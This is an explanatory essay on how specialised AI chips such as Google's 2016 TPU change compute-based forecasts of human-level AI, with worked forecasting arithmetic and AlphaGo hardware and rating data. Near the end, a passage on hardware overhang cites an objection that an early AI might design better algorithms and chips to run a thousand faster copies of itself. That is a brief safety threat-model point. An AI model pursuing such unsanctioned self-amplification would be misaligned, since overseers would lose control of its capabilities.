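# How specialised AI hardware changes estimates of when human-level AI will arrive

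## Computing power, Moore's law and estimates of when human-level AI arrives

Forecasters often predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities by estimating how much computing power this would require, comparing that with what researchers can use today, and extending the growth of computing power until the two meet. Specialised chips give up flexibility to perform a narrow class of calculations faster, and their arrival can raise the available computing power in a single jump. This may make the forecast date earlier or later, depending on where the forecaster's growth rate came from. Jim Babcock made this argument in May 2016, after Google revealed a chip for neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI.

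In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation available to, or used by, a system. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Older forecasts use processor instructions instead.

### Moore's law and its neighbours

Moore's law concerns transistors, the microscopic switches that make up digital circuits. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. He estimated that the number of components that minimised this cost was 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970. In 1975 he lowered the rate, writing that the new slope "might approximate a doubling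 every two years" (quoted by WikiChip, a hardware reference site). People now call the two-year version Moore's law.

Moore's law strictly describes the number of transistors on a chip, but many writers also use the name for growth in price-performance, the compute that a dollar of hardware buys. Soft Machines' blog post *Moore's Law, past and future* distinguishes the strict sense from the loose one. According to the post, the loose one held from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, when computing power grew by about 50% a year, and growth has slowed substantially since. The loose sense matters more for AI forecasts because researchers have limited budgets and need compute rather than transistors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who traced seventy years of AI progress to the "continued exponentially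 falling cost per unit of computation".

Energy efficiency, the number of computations per unit of electricity, doubled about every year and a half until 2000 and about every two and a half years after that. It limits how much a chip can do before it overheats, and this limit broke the old link between more transistors and faster processors.

### Why processors stopped getting faster

For decades, transistors became faster as they shrank, and each one needed less power, so the power per square millimetre of chip stayed about the same. Robert Dennard described this relation in the 1970s, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. It held mainly because smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, and the energy of one switching operation falls with the square of the voltage. Designers could therefore fit more transistors into the same area and switch them more often without producing more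 heat.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two reasons why the voltage then stopped falling. Engineers had difficulty going below one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. From then on, a faster clock (the signal that sets the pace of a processor's steps) made the chip hotter. The post says clock speeds stopped rising in 2007. According to Hennessy and Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019), Dennard scaling slowed sharply in 2007 and was almost gone by 2012. Moore's law in the strict sense lasted longer but also weakened. By their figures, chips in 2018 were about 15-fold behind the two-year doubling, a lag of nearly four doublings or about eight years.

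Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps only when a program can be split into parts that run at the same time. Hennessy and Patterson calculate that if just 1% of the running time goes to steps that must run one after another, a chip with 64 cores is about 35 times as fast as a chip with one, but draws power for all 64. As a result, growth in the speed of ordinary processors slowed from 52% a year in the best period to 23% after the end of Dennard scaling, then to 12%, and finally to about 3%.

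### What a specialised chip leaves out

Chips kept gaining transistors, but general processors used them poorly, which left room for a different kind of design. A general processor, or CPU, has to run any program, including ones whose next step depends on a result that is not ready yet. To avoid sitting idle, it predicts which way the program will go and starts work early. Hennessy and Patterson describe a typical modern core with up to 60 instructions in progress at once, about 15 of them branches, where the program could go either way. To keep wasted work down to 10%, the processor would have to predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, and few programs are regular enough for that. In tests on an Intel processor, an average of 19% of instructions were wasted. The circuits that manage prediction also take up area and power, whether or not the predictions are right.

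The calculations in a neural network consist largely of multiplications and additions on big tables of numbers, in an order the programmer knows beforehand. A chip built for this work can apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which removes the need for most of the control circuitry. Control circuitry takes up 2% of the area of Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), the chip that prompted Babcock's argument.

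Using shorter numbers also saves energy and chip space. CPUs usually handle numbers of 32 or 64 binary digits (bits), a precision that neural networks seldom need. A trained network often runs well on whole numbers of 8 bits or even 4. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes less than a third of the energy of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, and the smaller circuit leaves room for more multipliers on the chip.

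Moving data uses the most energy, though. Reading from even a small memory on the chip takes about 200 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit numbers, according to Hennessy and Patterson, and reading from memory outside the chip takes far more. CPUs keep copies of recently used data in nearby caches, which can consume half of the processor's energy. Software can schedule a neural network's data movement in advance, so a specialised chip can omit much of this caching hardware and reuse each number while it is still stored nearby. Domain-specific programming languages also help, because they make the pattern of the calculation explicit for the software that maps it onto the chip.

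All of these savings have a limit. Once control takes up only 2% of the chip, a designer has almost none left to remove, and a number cannot be shorter than one bit. This is the argument for treating specialisation as a one-time gain, which raises the level of compute once and cannot be repeated. How close any real chip is to these limits is an empirical question.

### From general processors to single-purpose chips

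Chips range from flexible to specialised. The graphics processing unit (GPU) is less flexible than the CPU and has many simple cores that work in parallel. Manufacturers first made GPUs to draw images, where the same operation applies to millions of points, and the design also suited neural networks. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is the most specialised, with circuits fixed for one application. Hennessy and Patterson distinguish single-function ASICs, which often run code that rarely changes, from the TPU, which remains programmable within its domain and can run neural networks that did not exist when Google designed it.

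Specialised chips took a long time to become attractive for two reasons. General-purpose chips sold in such large numbers that their makers could spread the cost of design over many units, and CPUs improved so quickly that a specialised chip soon lost its lead. If CPUs improve by 52% a year, a chip ten times as fast as the best CPU of the day loses its lead in five and a half years. If they improve by 3% a year, the lead lasts nearly eighty years. *AI Chips*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, attributes the shift to specialised chips to changes in the same two factors, growing demand for AI and the slowdown in CPUs. It puts the advantage of AI chips over CPUs at tens to thousands of times, and equates a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's law.

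Such figures also need qualifying because AI systems use compute for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a great many examples. Inference runs the finished model on new inputs. Training generally needs numbers with a fractional part, at 16 or 32 bits, while inference can use short whole numbers, so a chip that is excellent for inference may be useless for training. The first TPU did only inference. A faster inference chip makes an existing model cheaper to run, but it does not by itself let a laboratory train a larger one.

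### The three parts of an estimate

An estimate of AI's arrival based on compute has three parts: the level needed, today's level, and the growth rate. Because growth multiplies, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which they can add and subtract. With N for the compute needed, C for today's compute, and g for growth in orders of magnitude per year,

years to wait = (log₁₀ N − log₁₀ C) / g.

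The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), for example, compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion. In *Power and Presence*, he judged the retina to be worth 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) and the brain, which is 100,000 times larger, to be worth 100 million MIPS. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, used an extension of Moravec's graph to estimate that $1,000 bought about 2.3 million MIPS in 2015, which is 1.64 orders of magnitude below the brain's level. Grace also equated a 30-fold improvement in price-performance, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, with about six years of progress, which is 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about six and a half years, so hardware costing $1,000 should have reached the brain's level in about 2021. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human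 brain?* (1998) had predicted cheap machines of this power for the 2020s.

Some inputs to this estimate are less certain than others. Grace's own estimate of the 2015 price was three times what the graph implied, which adds half an order of magnitude to the gap and two years to the wait. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as Moravec estimated, the date is four years later, and published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten. Halving the growth rate doubles the whole wait, to thirteen years. The growth rate also determines how many years of progress a new chip represents. CSET's thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude, or twelve years at Grace's rate. CSET arrived at 26 years because it measured the gain against the slower improvement of CPUs.

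Enough hardware does not by itself produce a working AI. Moravec linked the two by observing that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite him with approval but list data and algorithmic efficiency alongside compute as causes of past progress. Some forecasters account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, object that the step from the brain's compute to human-level AI remains an undemonstrated assumption. The objection seems right, and it applies to every estimate based on the brain's compute.

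The computing power needed also depends on what counts as human-level AI, which many authors call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND Corporation review largely drafted by language models and checked by staff, define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Shah and colleagues define it as a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition can affect the estimated date more than anything about chips, so a date is of little use without one. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the RAND review, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

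### Two sources for the growth rate

A long-run estimate, like Moravec's forecast, takes its growth rate from a trend fitted over decades, such as the falling price of compute. A recent-progress estimate extends the pace of the last few years or months, in either compute or a direct measure of what AI systems can do.

Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. That is 0.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.25 that Grace used for hardware price-performance. Price-performance improving at Grace's rate would account for less than half of that growth, and the rest has to come chiefly from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Forecasts also depend on which period is extrapolated, even within one short data series. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their time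 horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues estimated that AI systems would be able to complete week-long projects in the late 2020s if the trend since 2019 continued, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued.

Recent progress and trends over decades are both unreliable guides to future progress. Recent progress combines the effects of larger budgets, better algorithms and a new type of chip. Only some of these causes can continue, and the headline rate does not separate them. A trend over decades averages out most single events, but the physical process behind it may have since ended, as Dennard scaling did.

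## Google's 2016 chip announcement and the argument about timelines

### What Google announced

On 18 May 2016, at its annual developer conference, Google revealed that it had designed its own chip for neural networks, the TPU, and had been running it in its data centres for more than a year. In a blog post published the same day, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, Google hardware engineer Norm Jouppi (2016) put the gain in performance per watt at an order of magnitude. He called this "roughly equivalent to fast-forwarding technology about seven years into the future", or three generations of Moore's law, and attributed the gain to lower numerical precision. Google was already using the chip to rank search results and improve its maps. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, had run on it two months earlier, when it beat the champion Lee Sedol.

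Reporters at the conference quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, differently on the chip's performance per watt. TechCentral.ie's *Google TPU* (2016) quotes him as saying it was "an order of magnitude higher" than that of any GPU or FPGA on sale. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016) quotes him as saying "orders of magnitude higher", which would mean at least a hundredfold. Jouppi's written figure of one order of magnitude is safer to rely on, and he repeated it in a later interview.

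Performance per watt is also different from speed. Popular Science's *How Google’s New A.I. Microchips Take A Page From Bitcoin Miners* gives the example of a chip that is only slightly faster than others but uses much less power. If the power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run, a tenfold gain per watt means roughly ten times as much calculation. If the price of chips is the limit, the increase is much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity makes up a third of the cost of computing, and that a new chip has the same price and speed as the old one but uses a tenth of the power. The cost of each calculation then falls by 30%, so the same budget buys 1.4 times as much compute, a gain of 0.15 orders of magnitude instead of one.

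Google's conversion of a tenfold gain into seven years is roughly right. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so tenfold growth in seven years means a doubling every 2.1 years, close to the two years of Moore's law. Google's "three generations" is slightly rounded, since three doublings give only an eightfold gain. The conversion also depends on which trend is used. The energy efficiency of computers, which is closest to what Google measured, had been doubling about every two and a half years since 2000, and at that pace a tenfold gain takes 8.3 years.

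Some readers took Google to mean that it had sped up Moore's law. TechCentral.ie, for example, ran a headline that the chip could advance Moore's law seven years into the future. In an interview for TechRadar's *Google's Tensor Processing Unit explained*, Jouppi explained that Google had not moved Moore's law forward, but that a specialised chip gave about the same benefit as a general-purpose processor built with technology three generations better. Chip manufacturing had not advanced, so the next generation of transistors would arrive no sooner. Google had gained an advantage in one class of calculations, at one point in time. Babcock's argument depends on whether such an advantage is evidence about future growth.

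### Babcock's two-sided conclusion

Jim Babcock responded within days with *What Google's TPUs Mean for AI Timing and Safety*, an article on the blog Concept Space Cartography. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, republished it. Babcock first argued that the chip brought AGI closer, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and use algorithms that were too demanding for older hardware.

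Babcock argued that forecasters who had based their estimates on "the very high rate of progress in the past year" should now expect AGI later, because part of that progress came from the chip's "one-time gain that can't be repeated". In Babcock's view, those who had extrapolated Moore's law, or the rate of progress before that year, should expect it sooner.

The TPU brought AGI closer, but learning about it could lead a forecaster to expect AGI later than before. Google had used the chip for more than a year before announcing it, so the announcement didn't make AI any more advanced. It did give outsiders new information about what had caused the progress they had seen. A forecaster who had attributed that progress to causes that would continue, such as steadily improving algorithms, had been too optimistic about the following years.

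The argument depends on the gain being unrepeatable, which Babcock supported by describing what the chip left out. GPUs had circuits that neural networks do not need. Much of Nvidia's newest design at the time was units for 64-bit numbers, and its 32-bit units also handled 16-bit numbers in a special mode, probably less efficiently than dedicated circuits would. A TPU could omit such hardware, along with circuits for trigonometric functions and probably for division. Babcock was not sure that these savings added up to an order of magnitude, and suspected that Google also used undisclosed methods.

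### The arithmetic

Babcock gave no numbers for the size of either revision, but a simple model supplies them. If G stands for the gap in orders of magnitude and g, as before, for the growth per year, the formula for the wait shortens to

years remaining = G / g.

A new type of chip adds a jump, J, to the level of compute once. It leaves g as it was.

In Google's own figures, for example, tenfold growth in seven years gives a trend of 1/7 of an order of magnitude a year, and the chip is a jump of one order of magnitude. Suppose the goal is four orders of magnitude above today's level, with the chip included.

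The recent-progress forecaster extrapolates from what AI systems achieved over the past year. These achievements already include the effect of the chip, although the forecaster does not know it exists. Progress over the year was 1/7 + 1 = 8/7 orders of magnitude, and at that pace the remaining four orders take 3.5 years. Once the forecaster learns that one order came from the chip, they extrapolate only the other 1/7 a year, and the estimate rises to 28 years.

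The long-run forecaster estimates today's level from the price and performance of chips on the market, which do not include Google's. This estimate is one order of magnitude too low, so the forecaster sees a gap of five orders and expects a wait of 35 years. After the announcement, the forecaster revises the gap to four orders and the wait to 28 years.

| Forecaster | Gap before the news | Rate before the news | Wait before | Wait after |
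|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 4 orders | 8/7 a year | 3.5 years | 28 years |
| Long-run trend | 5 orders | 1/7 a year | 35 years | 28 years |

The two forecasters now agree because they use the same model, with the same gap and growth rate. The same fact corrected the rate one of them had assumed and the level the other had assumed.

The long-run forecaster's error is in the starting level and enters only once, so the date moves by J/g, or seven years, however far away the goal is. The recent-progress forecaster's error is in the growth rate and accumulates over the whole forecast, so the correction grows with the distance to the goal. The wait has to be multiplied by (g + J)/g, which is eight in this example. If the goal were only one order of magnitude away, this forecaster's estimate would change from about ten months to about seven years.

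The size of the correction also depends on how many years of data the forecaster uses. If a jump falls within a period of w years, the average rate over that period is g + J/w. The expected wait is 3.5 years with one year of data, as above, 11.7 years with five, and 18.7 years with fourteen. Most real forecasters fall between the two in the table, so the news should change their estimates less than it changes the estimate of someone who extrapolates from a single year.

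Jumps of this sort fit a standard statistical model. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift and applied the model to historical data on 53 technologies. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The cost does not tend to return to its old path, so an unusually good year leaves the technology permanently ahead, but the best guess for the change in each later year is still the drift. Farmer and Lafond also allowed the shocks to be correlated, so that one unusual year is some evidence about the next. When they compared forecasts made from past dates with what had happened, the model described the size of the errors well.

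The model concerns the cost of technologies rather than the abilities of AI systems, but it shows why a single year is a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. If the shocks are independent, the uncertainty in the estimated drift falls with the square root of the number of years, so a rate taken from one year is five times as uncertain as one taken from 25. A forecaster using this reasoning would have discounted most of the past year's rapid progress before hearing of the TPU. For that forecaster, the announcement explains why the year was unusual but changes the estimated growth rate very little.

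### Where the argument weakens

The example assumes that neither forecaster expected a jump. Babcock considered the move from GPUs to more specialised processors "pretty inevitable" and was unsure only of the date. Chip engineers had thought so for years. Jouppi told TechRadar that the benefits of specialisation were well known in his industry and cited slides by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University. In the slides, *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz concluded that "more performance will require application specialization" because transistor voltages had stopped falling. The slides appear to date from the mid-2000s, about ten years before Google's announcement.

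A long-run forecaster who had read Horowitz and allowed for a tenfold jump would have had little to revise. If the goal was five orders of magnitude away and the forecaster counted on specialisation for one of them, the expected wait was already 28 years. In the simple model, the date of the jump does not matter as long as it comes before the goal is reached, because the trend and the jump add up to the same total in either order. The announcement still removes the doubt about whether the jump will happen. If the forecaster had given an 80% chance to a jump in time and a 20% chance to none, the average expected wait was 29.4 years, and the news shortens it by 1.4 years instead of seven.

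Expecting specialised chips would not have given the same protection to a forecaster who relied on recent progress. Google had kept its chip secret, so even a forecaster who was sure such chips would come could not have known that one had already contributed to the past year's results.

It is harder to determine how much of the past year's progress came from the chip. Babcock wrote that the chip explained "some" of it, whereas the worked example assumes a full order of magnitude out of 8/7. If the chip explains only half an order, and the rest came from causes that will continue, the corrected rate is 9/14 of an order a year and the wait is 6.2 years, not 28. If it explains nine tenths of an order, the wait is 16.5 years. The direction of Babcock's conclusion is the same in each case, but its size depends heavily on the chip's share of the progress, which nobody outside Google could have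 measured from the announcement. One way to estimate that share is to compare AlphaGo's playing strength on different hardware.

The rate of progress that remains after subtracting the chip's contribution may not continue, because a one-off increase in spending may explain part of it. Babcock's reasoning applies to every temporary cause of recent progress, and a new type of chip is one example, which was announced publicly with a figure attached.

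The argument also applies only to forecasts that extrapolate a rate of progress. Rapid progress can change a forecaster's estimate of how advanced AI already is. For example, a forecaster who had thought AI was many years away from beating a Go champion might have concluded from AlphaGo's victory that AI was more advanced than expected. The news about the TPU is no reason to withdraw that conclusion, because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol whatever hardware it ran on.

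The news does matter for estimates of how much compute a given ability requires. Babcock noted that everyone had thought AlphaGo ran on GPUs, so anyone who estimated the needs of human-level AI by scaling up from AlphaGo would have started from the wrong amount of compute. If AlphaGo in fact had ten times as much compute as they assumed, their estimates of what human-level AI needs and of what is available today both rise by one order of magnitude, so the gap stays at five orders and the wait at 35 years. Babcock's claim that human-level AI will arrive sooner therefore holds for forecasters who take the compute requirement from an independent source, as Moravec took it from the brain, but not for those who infer it from the performance of existing AI systems, unless they already knew what hardware those systems used.

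Babcock's opening point, that more computing power allows more experiments, raises a further difficulty. If these experiments lead to better algorithms or chips, the jump raises the growth rate as well as the level. With growth of 1/5 of an order of magnitude a year instead of 1/7, the four remaining orders take 20 years instead of 28. This strengthens the long-run forecaster's case for an earlier date. It also reduces the delay for the recent-progress forecaster, but is unlikely to cancel it, since the growth rate would have to rise eightfold and stay there to restore the original 3.5 years.

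AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) lists several ways such a feedback could work: AI tools that speed up research, revenue that pays for larger projects, and the investment and talent that flow to a field once it shows results. These effects may not last. Economists contrast the electric light, which raised productivity to a higher level but added little after that, with the electric dynamo, which led to a long series of new products and ways of organising work. A chip that let researchers finish a backlog of postponed experiments would resemble the electric light. The growth rate would rise permanently only if each round of results made the next easier to obtain.

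The first TPU was also less useful for research than Babcock supposed. Babcock described TPUs as processors that "train neural nets quickly", but the chip did only inference. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead had suspected this at the conference, and TechCentral.ie quoted him the next day: "It's not doing the teaching or learning." Most experiments in machine learning involve training new models. The TPU could still help indirectly, by taking over work that would otherwise occupy GPUs, and directly in projects such as AlphaGo, where a trained network has to evaluate many positions. Its limited use in research makes a large increase in the growth rate less likely. The jump is also smaller for any forecast that counts training compute, because the level relevant to such a forecast had hardly changed.

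Babcock's conclusion about recent-progress forecasts is more robust than the one about long-run forecasts. It holds only if the chip caused a noticeable part of the past year's progress and the gain is temporary. The conclusion about long-run forecasts holds only if the forecaster did not expect the jump, left it out of the estimate of today's compute, and has an estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI that does not rise with it.

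### Jumps that recur

Even if a particular jump in hardware performance can't be repeated, a different one may follow. In Babcock's own account, researchers mostly ran machine learning on CPUs until about 2008, then moved to GPUs, which Babcock said performed the central operations more than ten times as fast. If Google's chip brought another factor of ten in 2015, two jumps of this size had occurred within about seven years.

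Suppose that a jump of one order of magnitude comes every 14 years on top of the trend. The average rate is then 1/7 + 1/14 = 3/14 of an order a year, and the remaining four orders take 18.7 years on average instead of 28. The exact date depends on when the next jump falls. If one has just happened, the trend and the next jump together supply three orders in 14 years, and the last order takes another seven, for a total of 21 years. A literal reading of Babcock's history would suggest a jump every seven years, which would raise the average rate to 2/7 and shorten the wait to 14 years. But two events are very weak evidence for a regular interval, and a forecaster who picked this figure would be repeating the error of extrapolating from a short and unusually fast period.

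Other technologies show that a steady trend may consist of separate jumps. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes how the capacity of optical fibre cables, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, grew fairly steadily for decades through a series of S-curves. Each new design improved quickly, then levelled off until engineers found the next. Most transitions required one important change. The step from the third generation to the fourth required three at once, so it came late, and growth was then unusually fast until capacity caught up with the old trend. The record energies of particle accelerators followed three such curves between about 1930 and 2010. Each new fibre design was a one-time gain, but a forecaster who expected no further designs would have underestimated later growth.

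Suppose a long-run forecaster fits a trend to several decades in which jumps occurred and gets a slope of 3/14. That slope already includes the average contribution of past jumps, so adding an allowance for future jumps would count them twice. Lowering the slope because the latest jump was "one-time" would be just as wrong, as long as jumps keep occurring as often as before.

How much a new chip should change such a forecast depends on where the forecast starts. A forecaster who projects from the latest known level, as in the random-walk model, still has to raise that level by one order of magnitude. The gap then falls from five orders to four, and at 3/14 of an order a year the wait falls from 23.3 years to 18.7. A forecaster who projects from the fitted line should change nothing if the chip only brought computing back up to that line, because the line already allowed for the recovery.

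A one-time jump and a recurring jump can therefore look identical in the data. Fourteen years of observations containing a single jump of one order of magnitude give an average rate of 3/14, whether or not more jumps will follow. The two forecasts differ by about nine years, 28 against 18.7, and curve fitting cannot show which is right. Choosing between them requires engineering knowledge of how much inefficiency the next design could still remove. The limits are fairly close for savings on control circuitry and numerical precision. They are less obvious for memory, connections between chips and designs built around one kind of network, and the later history of Nvidia's chips provides better evidence than anything available in May 2016.

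### Whether an early jump is safer

Babcock also claimed that the jump was safer in 2015 than it would have been when AI was close to human level. A sudden increase in computing power then could carry AI past the levels at which researchers would have the best opportunities to study it and make it safe. The simple model supports this. An early jump and a jump just before the goal lead to the same arrival date, but the last order of magnitude takes seven years in the first case and no time in the second. AI Impacts gives a reason to value those years in *Cruxes for overhang*: safety researchers near the end have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. But if the chip also speeds up research, an early jump brings the arrival date forward and some of the extra time disappears. Historical evidence is of little help. AI Impacts searched several hundred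 graphs of technological progress and found no good example of a technology that an outside event had halted and that then caught up with its earlier trend, but it was looking for the effects of bans and wars, not of a chip design that came late. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the more general argument that using all available hardware early keeps progress gradual. It objects that an AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that allowed a thousand faster copies to run. Babcock's claim is narrower, since it compares two dates for a jump that happens in any case, but the objection still limits it. An early jump does not prevent another when AI is near human level, and an AI capable of chip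 design could cause that later jump.

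## AlphaGo and the first TPU: how much progress the chip explained

Babcock's advice to expect AI later depends on how much of the rapid progress of 2015 and 2016 came from Google's chip. Later publications allow a rough estimate for Go. Google's engineers compared the chip with its rivals in 2017, and DeepMind released the strength ratings and hardware of successive versions of AlphaGo. Go is one narrow ability, so the estimate does not carry over directly to AI as a whole. But AlphaGo's victories did much to make progress look fast, and few results from the period have such detailed hardware figures.

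### A grid of 65,536 multipliers

In 2013 Google projected that it would need twice as many data centres to run its speech-recognition neural networks if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google then set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had it in service within 15 months. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

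The core of the chip is a grid of 65,536 units, arranged in 256 rows and 256 columns. Each unit multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers and adds the result to a running total. The grid runs at 700 million steps per second, which gives a peak of 92 trillion operations per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. The chip loads a block of the network's parameters into the grid before the input data flow through from the left, and the parameters stay in place while they do. Each unit passes its input to the next unit in the row, so one read from memory serves 256 multiplications.

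Using short whole numbers let the TPU fit so many multipliers. According to figures that Jouppi and colleagues cite, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit numbers with fractional parts. The savings are larger for addition, 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area. Because the TPU had so little control circuitry, arithmetic units could fill 30% of the chip and data memory another 37%. One TPU had 25 times as many multipliers as one chip of the Nvidia K80, a GPU that Google was using at the time, and drew less than half the power.

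### Google's measurements and Nvidia's reply

The tests covered six neural networks, including AlphaGo's, that represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres. Jouppi and colleagues ran each network on a TPU, an 18-core Intel Haswell processor and a K80, a GPU card with two chips. Weighted by Google's use of the six networks, one TPU was 29 times as fast as the Haswell and 15 times as fast as one K80 chip. Per watt, it did 83 times the work of the Haswell and 29 times that of the K80. The paper's headline figures, 15 to 30 times the speed and 30 to 80 times the operations per watt, are rounded from these results. The gains per watt exclude the ordinary processor that each TPU or GPU needs as a host. With the host included, they fall to 34 times over the Haswell and 16 times over the K80.

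The TPU was 60 times as fast as the K80 on one network and no faster on another, where it spent 62% of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. AlphaGo's network was one of the two convolutional networks, the type that suits images and Go boards, and the TPU was about 25 and 26 times as fast on these.

Some of Google's choices favoured the TPU. Google had switched off the K80's boost mode, which raises the clock speed by more than half, because it would have required more power and cooling for every card. On the one network where the engineers tried it, boost mode made the K80 1.4 times as fast but improved its work per watt by only a tenth. Limits on response time mattered more. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which held the K80 to 37% of its maximum output and the TPU to 80%. Without that limit, the TPU's lead over the K80 in this application would have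 been less than 8-fold instead of nearly 17-fold. The Haswell was also at a disadvantage because it mostly ran the networks with fractional numbers. If 8-bit arithmetic had helped on every network as much as on the one tested, the TPU's lead over the Haswell in work per watt would have shrunk from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

Nvidia replied within a week that Google had picked an old GPU, the K80, for its comparison. Its vice president Ian Buck said in The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* that Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 for scientific computing, before anyone had tried deep learning on GPUs. Nvidia preferred a comparison with the P40, a 2016 GPU that also handled 8-bit whole numbers, at a peak of 47 trillion operations per second by Nvidia's figures. Justin Johnson, then a doctoral student at Stanford, calculated from the published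 specifications that the TPU was still about 1.9 times as fast as the P40 and 6.5 times as energy-efficient, according to The Register's *Revealed*. But peak speed is a poor guide to actual output. A reader commenting under Armasu's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* quoted the opposite result, that the P40 seemed to be twice as fast.

Jouppi and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They wrote that the P40 was not on sale in early 2015, and that nobody could know how much of its peak performance it would deliver within Google's time limits. They also estimated that the TPU would have been about three times as fast if it had used the K80's type of memory.

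The K80 is the right comparison for Google's gain in 2015, because Google could have used GPUs like it instead. The first TPU was about 1.2 orders of magnitude faster. About a year later, the P40, a GPU sold on the open market, ran at between half and twice the TPU's speed, though it was still much less energy-efficient. The memory estimate also suggests that a specialised chip could have improved on the first TPU, even with the manufacturing technology of 2015.

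### AlphaGo's ratings

AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. One neural network, the policy network, suggested promising moves, and another, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. The program also ran rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end, on ordinary CPUs. A faster inference chip lets such a program examine more positions in the same time.

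DeepMind measured AlphaGo's strength in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. A player who is 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rated four versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move.

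| Version | Known for | Hardware in the tournament | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beating the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | winning 60 online games against top players, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | learning without human games, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

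Between the first two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind replaced GPUs with TPUs and the program's Elo rating rose by 595 points, which corresponds to odds of about 31 to 1 that the newer version would beat the older one. In the same months, DeepMind also enlarged the policy and value networks, trained them for longer, and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played with its full search instead of games played by the policy network alone. The 595 points are therefore a reasonable upper bound on the chip's contribution during play.

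AlphaGo gained its next 1,446 Elo points while using a twelfth as many TPUs. Silver and colleagues traced much of this gain to the design of the networks. In a separate test, switching to a newer design called a residual network added more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. They ran this test on games that AlphaGo Zero had already generated, so the two figures don't show exactly how much each change contributed to the 1,446 points. But they are large enough to show that AlphaGo could improve faster through better algorithms than it had when the chips changed.

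### What faster hardware could add

Separating the chip's effect from that of the other changes requires ratings for a single version of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. Silver (2016) published such ratings in *Nature* before the match with Lee Sedol.

| GPUs | CPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
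| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

A second GPU added 557 Elo points to AlphaGo's rating, but going from four GPUs to eight added 40. Going from eight to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added 278. The blog post *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) concluded that exponential growth in hardware had produced only roughly linear growth in Elo.

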